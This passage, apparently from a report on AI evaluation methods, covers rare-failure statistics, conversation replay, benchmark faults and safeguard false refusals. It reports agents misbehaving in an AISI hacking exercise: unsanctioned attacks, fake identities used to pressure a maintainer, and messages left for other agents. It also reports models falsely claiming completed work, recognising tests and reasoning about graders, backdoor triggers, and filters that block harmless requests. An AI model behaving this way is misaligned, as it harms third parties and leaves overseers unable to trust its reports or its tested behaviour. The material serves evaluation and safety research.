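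False reports about the model's own work fall between hallucination and cheating. Ordinary hallucination tests cover facts about the outside world, so they can miss an agent that claims to have run a check it skipped. Testers can catch this by comparing the agent's account with the log of its actions. Such reports matter to an office that relies on the work, and in a safety evaluation because people can't correct behaviour they don't know about. GPT-6.1 Astra failed partly on this point.

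Fixing small faults could make them less useful as warnings. METR cautions that it might become more concerned if future models show far fewer faults, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. It therefore approves of OpenAI's choice not to train against a model's written reasoning, since such training could teach the model to conceal its intentions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) similarly says that a model is easier to monitor when it writes down its intention to cheat.

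When developers build tests from real incidents, they could keep some of those tests out of training. If a model improves on the tests it trained on but not on the others, it has probably learned to pass those tests without losing the fault.

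## Estimating rare failures from ordinary use

Serious incidents are too rare to show up in most tests, but ordinary use produces millions of conversations in which smaller failures are easy to find. Evaluators can use these conversations to set an upper limit on how often a disaster could happen, though that limit is often too high to be reassuring.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose testers run a model 3,000 times and it never fails. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may simply not have come up. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the clean record leaves reasonably possible:

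(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a failure rate of up to about 0.1% is still possible after 3,000 trials without a failure. At that rate, a billion uses would produce a million failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

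| Clean trials | Highest rate still possible | Failures per billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

The rule holds only if testers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. Williams and colleagues allowed for missed failures when they searched about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would reliably catch a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten such kinds. They could therefore rule out only kinds more common than about 2.9 in 100,000 conversations, a limit nearly seven times as high as 3/n.

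The limit also applies only to the kind of use the testers sampled. If one user in a million is trying to make a pathogen, 100,000 ordinary conversations will probably include no such user. Finding no failures in those conversations would then be no evidence of how the model responds to requests for help making a pathogen, so dangerous-capability evaluators write such requests themselves.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

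Jones and colleagues found a way to learn more from tests that show no failures. A model might refuse the same dangerous request 999 times and answer it once. They define a query's elicitation probability as the share of responses to it that show the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that the model refused in testing can have very different elicitation probabilities, and the queries with the highest probabilities matter most at deployment.

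The researchers estimate this probability for every query in the test, take the ten highest values and fit a curve to them. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, the curve is

−log Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−k)

where C and k come from the fit. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the size of rare floods, gives some reason to expect this shape but doesn't guarantee it. The table shows an invented test of 1,000 queries.

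| Rank of the query | Elicitation probability | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The exponent shrinks by a third between the two measured rows, from 6 to 4, and the forecast applies the same ratio to each later row. Even if the developer has seen only refusals, it should expect the worst of 100,000 similar queries to work about once in 60 attempts.

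The chance of a harmful response also grows with the number of queries, just as the chance of success grows with repeated attempts at a single task. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and tested them on sets of up to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. However, the average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. A simpler method that fitted all the queries instead of the ten worst did worse, and underestimated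 the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the original method.

Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would write one particular sentence, because that is quick to compute. In a smaller experiment with complete answers, the researchers predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time, and 75% of their predictions were correct. They also tried the method in a setting closer to ordinary use. They instructed a model to act as, for example, a sales or medical assistant, and forecast how likely it was to choose a power-seeking option. The average error was only 5 percentage points, but the questions were multiple-choice, and a model's answers to such questions may not match its actions.

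The forecasts assume that queries after release will resemble the ones in the test, which they won't if attackers adapt to the model. They also assume that the ten highest values already reflect the extreme cases. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, but forecasting a billion uses from 1,000 queries means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but they haven't tested it at that scale, and their forecasts have no error bars.

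The method can completely miss a fault with an unusual trigger. For instance, the model trained on poisoned fish recipes misbehaved when a user mentioned fishing. If no query in the sample mentions fishing, the ten highest probabilities will reflect some other weakness, and the curve will forecast failures from that weakness instead.

The method also applies to risks that aren't catastrophic. A hospital could take 1,000 staff questions about medicines, measure how often the model recommends a tenfold overdose in response to each one, and forecast the worst case in a year's use.

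### Ten runs out of 122

A count from a dangerous-capability evaluation can make a failure look more common than it is in ordinary use. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, and another testing organisation reported similar behaviour the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

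Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 14%. Nearly all of them involved one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to 7% |

The last limit comes from the rule of three. The overall 8% depends on how many runs AISI gave each model, and it would probably have been higher with more runs of Mythos 5 and fewer of the others.

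The intervals are also too narrow because they were calculated as if the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If only four of the ten runs would have gone wrong without this help, the share would have been about 3%.

Even a precise figure would not measure how often agents behave this way in deployment. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

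To turn such a result into a deployment rate, evaluators would need to know how often each set of conditions occurs in real use and how often the model fails under each:

deployment rate = sum of (share of use × failure rate) over all conditions

Suppose one session in 100,000 resembles AISI's exercise and 8% of those sessions go wrong. Those sessions would add 8 failures per 10 million sessions. A failure rate of one in a million in all the other sessions would add about 10, and the exercise provides no estimate of that rate.

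The result still suggests what a company whose coding agents have internet access could test. The company could give its agents tasks that they can't complete within the rules and see what they do. It should also include solvable tasks, since some of AISI's agents broke the limits even when they had everything they needed.

### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can avoid much of this conversion by sampling real use directly. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced "production evaluations", a method of replaying real conversations with a new model. Williams and colleagues checked its forecasts against about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for tests built from deliberately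 difficult prompts.

Predicting the rate itself was harder. The table gives the number of bad replies per 100,000.

| Kind of content | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

For harassment, the developer would have predicted the rate more accurately by assuming no change than by using replay. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming no change, though it was more accurate for most of the kinds whose rates changed substantially.

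The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the replay software and the real product. The researchers estimate that without those differences, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

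Outsiders can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to share. Nearly all their estimated fault rates were within about elevenfold of the real rates, close enough to separate common faults from rare ones. The errors were about 37 times larger for faults related to tool use, such as lying about a completed task, than for other faults. The old chats contain little tool use, so they are least informative about the settings where agents did the most damage in 2026.

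A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing among a million recent ones. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling situations in which failure is more likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose agents run into a permission block in one session out of 1,000. If testers replay 100,000 of those sessions and find ten serious failures, the failure rate in them is 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one failure in 10 million sessions overall.

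This works only if the testers guess correctly where the failures are. Old conversations also can't reveal a failure that depends on a tool the previous model didn't have. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, accepts that some faults will appear only after release and proposes looking for them in users' responses.

### When a model recognises a test

Replay can also reduce evaluation awareness, since real conversations give a model less reason to suspect it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

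Williams and colleagues measured the problem in GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to decide which transcripts came from tests. They also checked the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone would monitor or grade its work.

| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The copy identified the transcript as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% |
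| The model wrote that it was in a test | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model reasoned about monitoring or grading | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

The first row covers every kind of conventional test in the study, including mathematics and coding, while the other two cover only alignment tests. On all three measures, replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. Conventional tests were often easy to spot from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

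A clean record can be very weak evidence that failures are rare if the model can tell when it is being tested (evaluation awareness). In the worst case, a model recognises 99% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Only 30 of 3,000 clean trials would then be informative, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 10% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested.

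The test could also overstate the risk, because a model that thinks the people in a scenario are fictional may do things to them that it would not do to actual people. AISI doesn't know to what extent its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

Realistic tests are harder to build for agents because a replay has to reproduce files, websites and the results of earlier actions. In an experiment with OpenAI's internal coding sessions, Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools. When that model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, a judging model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, it did so 11.6% of the time.

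A model may still suspect that it is being tested, however good the simulation is. In a forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, one commenter points out that a tool error or an unexpectedly edited file can make a model suspect a test even in real use. Agents often misbehave after such obstacles, so evaluators can't simply leave these cases out.

### Injury rates and a refinery explosion

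The idea that small accidents predict large ones is older than AI. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. If the ratio always held, a company that halved its minor injuries could expect to halve its major ones.

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP had greatly improved its injury rates in the years before. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) found that the company had mistaken the improvement for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions, which gave it "a false sense of confidence".

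The injuries BP had reduced came mostly from slips, falls, vehicle accidents and similar hazards. Explosions come from leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and failed alarms, so a company can prevent many falls without making an explosion less likely.

Regulators made a similar mistake. According to CBS News, the US Chemical Safety Board found that the workplace safety agency had concentrated on sites with high injury rates and so paid less attention to rare catastrophes.

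CSB's *Investigation Digest* notes that the unit that exploded had a long history of fires and releases of dangerous material. These smaller accidents were much better warnings than a sprained ankle, because they involved the same equipment and kinds of failure as the explosion.

Baker and colleagues warn that a long period without a disaster doesn't necessarily mean all is well and can make people complacent. If five refineries each run for six years without an explosion, then by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one explosion every two years across the group.

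### When the failures share a cause

Common failures are informative about rare ones only when they share a cause. In the simplest case, the common failure is an early step towards the rare one:

R = C × e + u

Here R is the rate of the rare failure, C is the rate of the common one, e is the chance that the common failure escalates, and u is the rate of disasters that begin in some other way. For leaks at a refinery, e is large enough to matter. For falls, e is close to zero, so BP could reduce C by any amount and leave R almost unchanged.

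An agent overstepping its limits may be an early step toward hacking, unlike a wrong date in a history essay. If the common failure is such a step, evaluators can use it to estimate the rate of the rare one without waiting for a disaster. Suppose they watch 100,000 simulated sessions and an agent oversteps its limits in 100 of them, so C, the rate of the common failure, is 1 in 1,000. They then restart the simulation 1,000 times from each of those 100 points and see ten serious attacks in 100,000 continuations, so e, the chance that the common failure leads to an attack, is 1 in 10,000. Multiplying C by e gives about one attack by this route in 10 million sessions. The estimate takes 200,000 runs, whereas tens of millions of ordinary sessions would produce only a few attacks. It is a minimum because it leaves out u, the rate of attacks that arise in other ways.

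The same calculation works for everyday harms. A hospital could count how often a model suggests a wrong dose and, separately, how often staff miss a wrong dose in a drill.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary and dangerous faults in AI models share a cause, but it is incomplete. Sheahan and Carroll used a model to check replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts for any misbehaviour. They compared the results with those from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages conversations to draw out high-stakes misbehaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. The two methods ranked 11 models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.97.

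One explanation for the agreement is that a single broad tendency affects both ordinary and high-stakes behaviour. Another is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as hallucination or following instructions badly, in which case the agreement is little evidence about rare ones. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. The two sets of scores also followed similar trends over time, so the models' release dates could explain part of the agreement. A more direct test would compare ordinary faults with Petri's results for each dangerous behaviour separately, among models released at about the same time.

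Even when failures share a cause, the chance of escalation can change as models improve. An older agent that overstepped its limits might have lacked the skill to do harm, while a newer one could break into a company's systems. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

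## Methods and institutions that serve both kinds of test

Evaluators can run a virology test and a hallucination test with the same software and analyse the results with the same formulas, even when the virology score can't predict the hallucination rate. Many mistakes can spoil both tests, so a fix that works for one is often useful for the other.

### Running both tests with the same software

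In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* announced that the institute had released Inspect, its software for testing language models, as open source. Evaluators can use it to write prompts, give a model tools, hold multi-turn conversations and have another model grade the answers. The institute's *Inspect* page offers more than 200 ready-made tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built much of Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests, with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. According to Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals*, the collection covers coding, mathematics, cybersecurity, safeguards, reasoning and general knowledge. AISI's *Inspect Evals* catalogue includes a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone pressures it to lie, and another of whether attackers can take over an agent. A developer can therefore test honesty and security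 without learning a new system for each.

Evaluators who keep a record of every attempt can also use the same answers for both purposes. But if they switched the filters off and used the highest reasoning setting, the answers won't show how the released product behaves. They would have to rerun the same questions with normal settings, which takes more computing time.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators keep complete logs of the model's answers and the grader's decisions, and record the model version, the settings and whether safeguards were on. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

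The network also separates how evaluators score answers from how they obtain them. Evaluators comparing models should always score answers the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompts depends on their purpose. They should keep a prompt constant to learn how it works across several models, but they should find the best prompt for each model to learn the limit of its ability.

Searching for the best prompt can inflate a score. If an evaluator tries 50 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 40% with each prompt, the best prompt will score about 51% by luck, assuming the results vary independently. The inflated score could cause a false alarm in a dangerous-capability evaluation, and in an everyday test it would make the product look better than it is.

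To avoid this, the network advises evaluators to divide the questions into three groups. They can use two to five questions to explore, 70% to 80% of the total to tune the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. These shares are a starting point, and a very large test needs a smaller share for tuning.

### How much a score can vary by chance

A score on 100 questions is an estimate of how well the model would do on all the similar questions that evaluators could have asked. The usual measure of its precision is the standard error:

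SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

This formula assumes that the questions are independent, but test writers often ask several questions about the same passage or experiment. A model that misunderstands the experiment may get all of them wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for a clustered standard error, which allows for such groups:

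SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/n²) · Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)]

In this formula, s_ic is the score on question i in group c, and s̄ is the average score. For each pair of questions in a group, the formula multiplies the two scores' differences from the average. The product is positive if the model gets both questions right or both wrong, so the standard error grows when the model tends to get questions in the same group right or wrong together.

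Suppose a biology test has five questions about each of 20 experiments. A model gets all five right for 12 experiments and all five wrong for the other eight, so it scores 60%.

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 separate questions | 4.9 points | 50.4% to 69.6% |
| 20 groups of five | 11.0 points | 39% to 81% |

If the danger threshold were 50%, the model would appear clearly above it under the simple method, but the clustered method would leave this in doubt. A hospital comparing two products on the same test could make a similar mistake and pay more for a difference due only to chance.

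The effect can be large in real tests. Miller found that clustering raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage. On a set of multilingual school maths problems, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. Repeated attempts at one question also form a group, so ten attempts at each of 12 hacking tasks don't provide 120 independent results.

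Very small tests need other methods. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the usual formula for standard error on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model completes six tasks out of six, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies no uncertainty. But a model that succeeds at only 61% of similar tasks would complete all six about 5% of the time. Dangerous-capability evaluators often have this few tasks because long, realistic ones take experts a lot of time to write.

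When two models answer the same questions, evaluators can reduce the uncertainty by comparing their answers question by question. If A and B are the models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores, the standard error of the difference is

SE(difference) = √(A² + B² − 2rAB)

If two scores each have a standard error of 3 points and their correlation is 0.5, the standard error of the difference between them is 3 points, compared with 4.2 if the evaluators ignore the correlation. Accounting for the correlation would therefore make a 7-point difference statistically significant. Evaluators can use the same comparison to check whether a safeguard has made a model less useful, as long as they use the same questions before and after adding it.

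Evaluators don't have to program these formulas themselves. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that calculates clustered and paired results from a table of answers. The paper also notes that evaluators still mostly report scores without error bars.

### Guidance from NIST

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works with leading developers to test their models. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide for companies that build, test or use AI. The guide applies to both kinds of test and covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results.

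A companion publication, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on all questions of that kind. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider intervals because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. Two models can therefore differ significantly on one test without good evidence that either would do better on new questions. Threat assessments and product reviews usually aren't about the exact questions in the test, so evaluators in both programmes mostly need generalized accuracy.

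NIST recommends considering a type of statistical model that estimates both the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each question. In a test on 22 leading language models, this method often gave more precise results than simpler ones, but it relies on more assumptions.

Repeating questions can also separate inconsistency from differences in difficulty. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about logical arguments. On the tables, they did better on some questions than others but tended to get the same result each time they repeated a question. On the logical arguments, their results on the same question varied more between attempts. A second attempt would therefore help more with the logical arguments.

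Researchers at Princeton, including members of the team behind the agent reliability study, think the draft guide gives too little weight to such differences. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), they ask NIST to make reliability a goal of testing alongside capability and repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft presented the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

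### Faulty questions and unreliable graders

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About 78% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were open to dispute. For instance, test writers can mean very different things by "harmlessness".

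Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. One common shortcut is to reuse exam questions, but quirks of the exam may affect the result. For example, a maths exam written for students without calculators will use convenient numbers, so a model's score may not show how well it handles less convenient ones. The review covers papers from 2018 to 2024 and excludes company tests that weren't published at a conference, so it can't show whether developers' own dangerous-capability evaluations have the same problems.

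More recent audits have looked for faults in individual questions. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used a Claude agent to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged a major fault, one that makes a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of them. The table shows some of the fields.

| Field | Tasks checked | Share with a major fault |
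|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |

These figures may be too high, because the agent makes mistakes too. The researchers tested an earlier version against 21 faults that the maintainers of one coding benchmark had identified independently. The agent found 14 of them, and 58% of its findings matched the maintainers' list. The true share of correct findings is probably higher, because the list was incomplete. On two scientific benchmarks, 50% and 41% of the agent's findings closely matched faults that other researchers had confirmed.

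However, many of the faults are real. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes 12 faults in a scientific benchmark, which the benchmark's own authors confirmed. These faults included tasks that nobody could solve and scoring rules that rejected correct answers.

A fault that lowers scores can make a model look safer in a dangerous-capability evaluation but less useful in a reliability test. Suppose 15% of the tasks in a test are unsolvable, and a model solves 60% of the rest. It will score 51%. If the threshold is 55%, a developer testing for danger may wrongly conclude that the model needs no extra protection, while a customer testing for reliability may reject a model that is good enough. The customer is more likely to find the fault, because people tend to investigate disappointing results more than reassuring ones.

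*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that when a model fails a task on every attempt, evaluators should check whether the task is broken before concluding that the model can't do it. This is especially important in dangerous-capability evaluations, where repeated failures look reassuring. Evaluators should first confirm that an expert or a prepared solution can pass the task.

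Errors in answer keys especially distort tests of calibration. Suppose a model is 90% confident in each answer and gets 90% right, but the answer key wrongly rejects a tenth of its correct answers. Its measured accuracy falls to 81%, so it appears overconfident by nine percentage points even though it is perfectly calibrated. The Princeton University researchers saw this effect in the airline tasks they used to test agents. When they removed tasks with known errors, nearly every agent's confidence predicted its success better.

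Automated graders are another common source of error. If evaluators compare a grader with human judgements, they can estimate s, the share of real mistakes it catches, and f, the share of good answers it wrongly marks as mistakes. They can then correct the result:

true error rate = (share marked wrong − f) / (s − f)

If a grader marks 12% of answers as wrong, catches 80% of mistakes and marks 5% of good answers as wrong, the corrected error rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 9.3%. Evaluators can use this formula for tax advice or virology, but they need separate human judgements for each, because a grader that catches mistakes in tax advice may miss them in virology.

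Human checks can also reveal faults that the grader was never meant to find. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group, tested whether models would steer homebuyers towards different areas because of their race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that people checking the raw data found hallucinations and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed.

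| Defect | Effect on a dangerous-capability evaluation | Effect on an everyday test | Fix for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks are unsolvable | The model looks less dangerous | The product looks less useful | Check that an expert can pass |
| The model has seen the answers | False alarm | The product looks too good | Keep some questions private |
| Related questions count as separate | The threshold result looks too certain | Chance differences look real | Use clustered standard errors |
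| The grader makes mistakes | Danger looks too high or too low | Quality looks too high or too low | Compare with human grading in that field |
| Refusals count as wrong answers | Filters hide what the model knows | Refusal looks like ignorance | Record refusals separately |

Other improvements don't carry over so easily. Drawing questions at random from ordinary use makes an everyday test more realistic, but a dangerous-capability evaluation built that way could contain no dangerous requests. Both kinds of evaluator should check that their test measures something beyond general capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies a related check to 56 benchmarks by examining whether each test's results agree with those of tests that measure the same thing and differ from those of tests that don't.

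### Safeguards need harmless requests too

Safeguard tests are part of both dangerous-capability evaluation and everyday reliability testing. If evaluators send a filter only dangerous requests, it can get a perfect score by blocking everything. They also need to send harmless requests on similar subjects to find out how many ordinary users it would turn away.

Suppose people ask a model a million biology questions, and 100 of them are dangerous. A filter that blocks 95% of the dangerous questions and 0.5% of the harmless ones would block 95 dangerous questions and about 5,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the blocked questions would be dangerous, because there are nearly 10,000 harmless questions for each dangerous one.

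The table compares this filter with two invented alternatives. The stricter filter catches 99% of dangerous questions but blocks 3% of harmless ones. In the last row, a second check reviews everything the original filter blocks. It keeps 95% of the dangerous questions blocked and releases 98% of the harmless ones.

| Safeguard | Dangerous questions stopped | Harmless questions blocked | Dangerous share of blocked questions |
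|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Stricter filter | 99 | about 30,000 | 0.3% |
| Original filter and second check | about 90 | about 100 | 47% |

The stricter filter stops four additional dangerous questions and blocks about 25,000 additional harmless ones. That might be worthwhile if a single answer could help cause a pandemic, but probably not if the answers are in textbooks. The second check saves nearly all the harmless questions but lets through about five additional dangerous ones. To choose between these safeguards, a developer needs dangerous-capability evaluators to estimate how much harm an answer could do, and everyday testers to estimate how much users lose when the model refuses.

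The figures are for single questions, but an attacker can keep rewording one. If each version has an independent 5% chance of getting past the original filter, the chance that at least one of 20 versions succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The developer can reduce this risk by suspending accounts after repeated blocks, but a student who keeps rewording a harmless question might also lose access.

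Measuring a low rate of false refusals takes many harmless questions. If a filter blocks none of 200 harmless test questions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the true rate, which would still allow 15,000 blocked questions in a million. The harmless questions also need to resemble what real users ask. Recipes and travel questions would make almost any biology filter look precise, while questions that experts have written to sound dangerous would make it look worse than it is in ordinary use.

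Published refusal rates show how much safeguards can vary. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 have the same weights, but GPT-6 Astra refused about three times as many of OpenAI's biological-risk questions. These rates don't measure false refusals in ordinary use, because OpenAI wrote the questions to test a risk and some of the refusals may be appropriate. Claude Fable 5's 9% rate of refusals and fallbacks on Humanity's Last Exam doesn't measure them either, because few users ask questions like those in the exam.

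Still, the gap between the two OpenAI models shows how a dangerous-capability finding can affect ordinary work. A high virology score may lead a developer to add a filter, which may block a student who asks why her PCR failed. The model would then be less useful to her even though its knowledge is unchanged. A benchmark that counts refusals as wrong answers would also make the model look less accurate.

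Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and treat a higher score as an early warning of danger when the model's capability hasn't changed. If a developer loosens a filter, for example, the model may score higher on an everyday biology test without having learned anything, although the looser filter could still make the model easier to misuse. Evaluators therefore need to record whether safeguards were on.

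Bowen and colleagues tested knowledge and refusal together in four older models. They used chemistry questions from WMDP to measure knowledge, then rewrote them as requests an attacker might make.

| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

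GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on knowledge but differed greatly in how often they complied, which a knowledge test alone would not have shown. On a compliance test alone, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro would have looked equally safe, even though o1 could give more help if someone got around the safeguards. A third column, with refusals of harmless chemistry questions, would show how often each model's caution keeps users from getting legitimate help.

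### Who publishes what

Developers publish much less about some everyday harms than outside researchers do. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with model releases and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They checked these for seven subjects, including bias, unequal performance between groups, privacy, environmental costs and data labellers' working conditions. They also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models.

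The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on every subject. A report got 0 for not mentioning the subject, 1 for mentioning it vaguely, 2 for giving a concrete result, and 3 for also explaining the test well enough for readers to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64.

Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside papers on each subject, so a paper they found on bias, for example, would nearly always contain a detailed test of bias. They included developers' release reports whether or not these covered any of the subjects. The scores measure only how much detail a source gives, so a well-described test could still be a bad one.

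Bias reporting declined and then may have recovered. Combining the study's quarterly averages gives these scores for developers' release reports:

| Period | Models | Average score for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 |
| January to June 2024 | 33 | 0.91 |
| July 2024 to June 2025 | 77 | 0.36 |
| July to September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 |

The last figure covers only 11 models, too few to show a lasting recovery. The averages also depend on which developers released models in each period. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta reported detailed bias tests for its early Llama models but mentioned such tests only vaguely for its latest release in the study. An interviewee from one commercial developer called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and said that developers often run such tests only if they help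 sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulators.

The study can't show that dangerous-capability evaluations have crowded out tests of bias. The researchers left out reports from AISI, METR and the testing organisation Apollo Research because they covered subjects such as biosecurity. Testing for crowding out would require scoring both kinds of reporting in the same documents and checking whether one falls as the other rises. A single document can include both everyday and dangerous-capability results, as OpenAI's system card for Sol and Luna does.

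### How government institutes divide the work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has concentrated on severe risks since its early days. The 2024 tests in its progress report covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and systems that act on their own. In February 2025, the government changed the institute's name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Other organisations can still use Inspect to test for bias, but they have to find their own staff and money.

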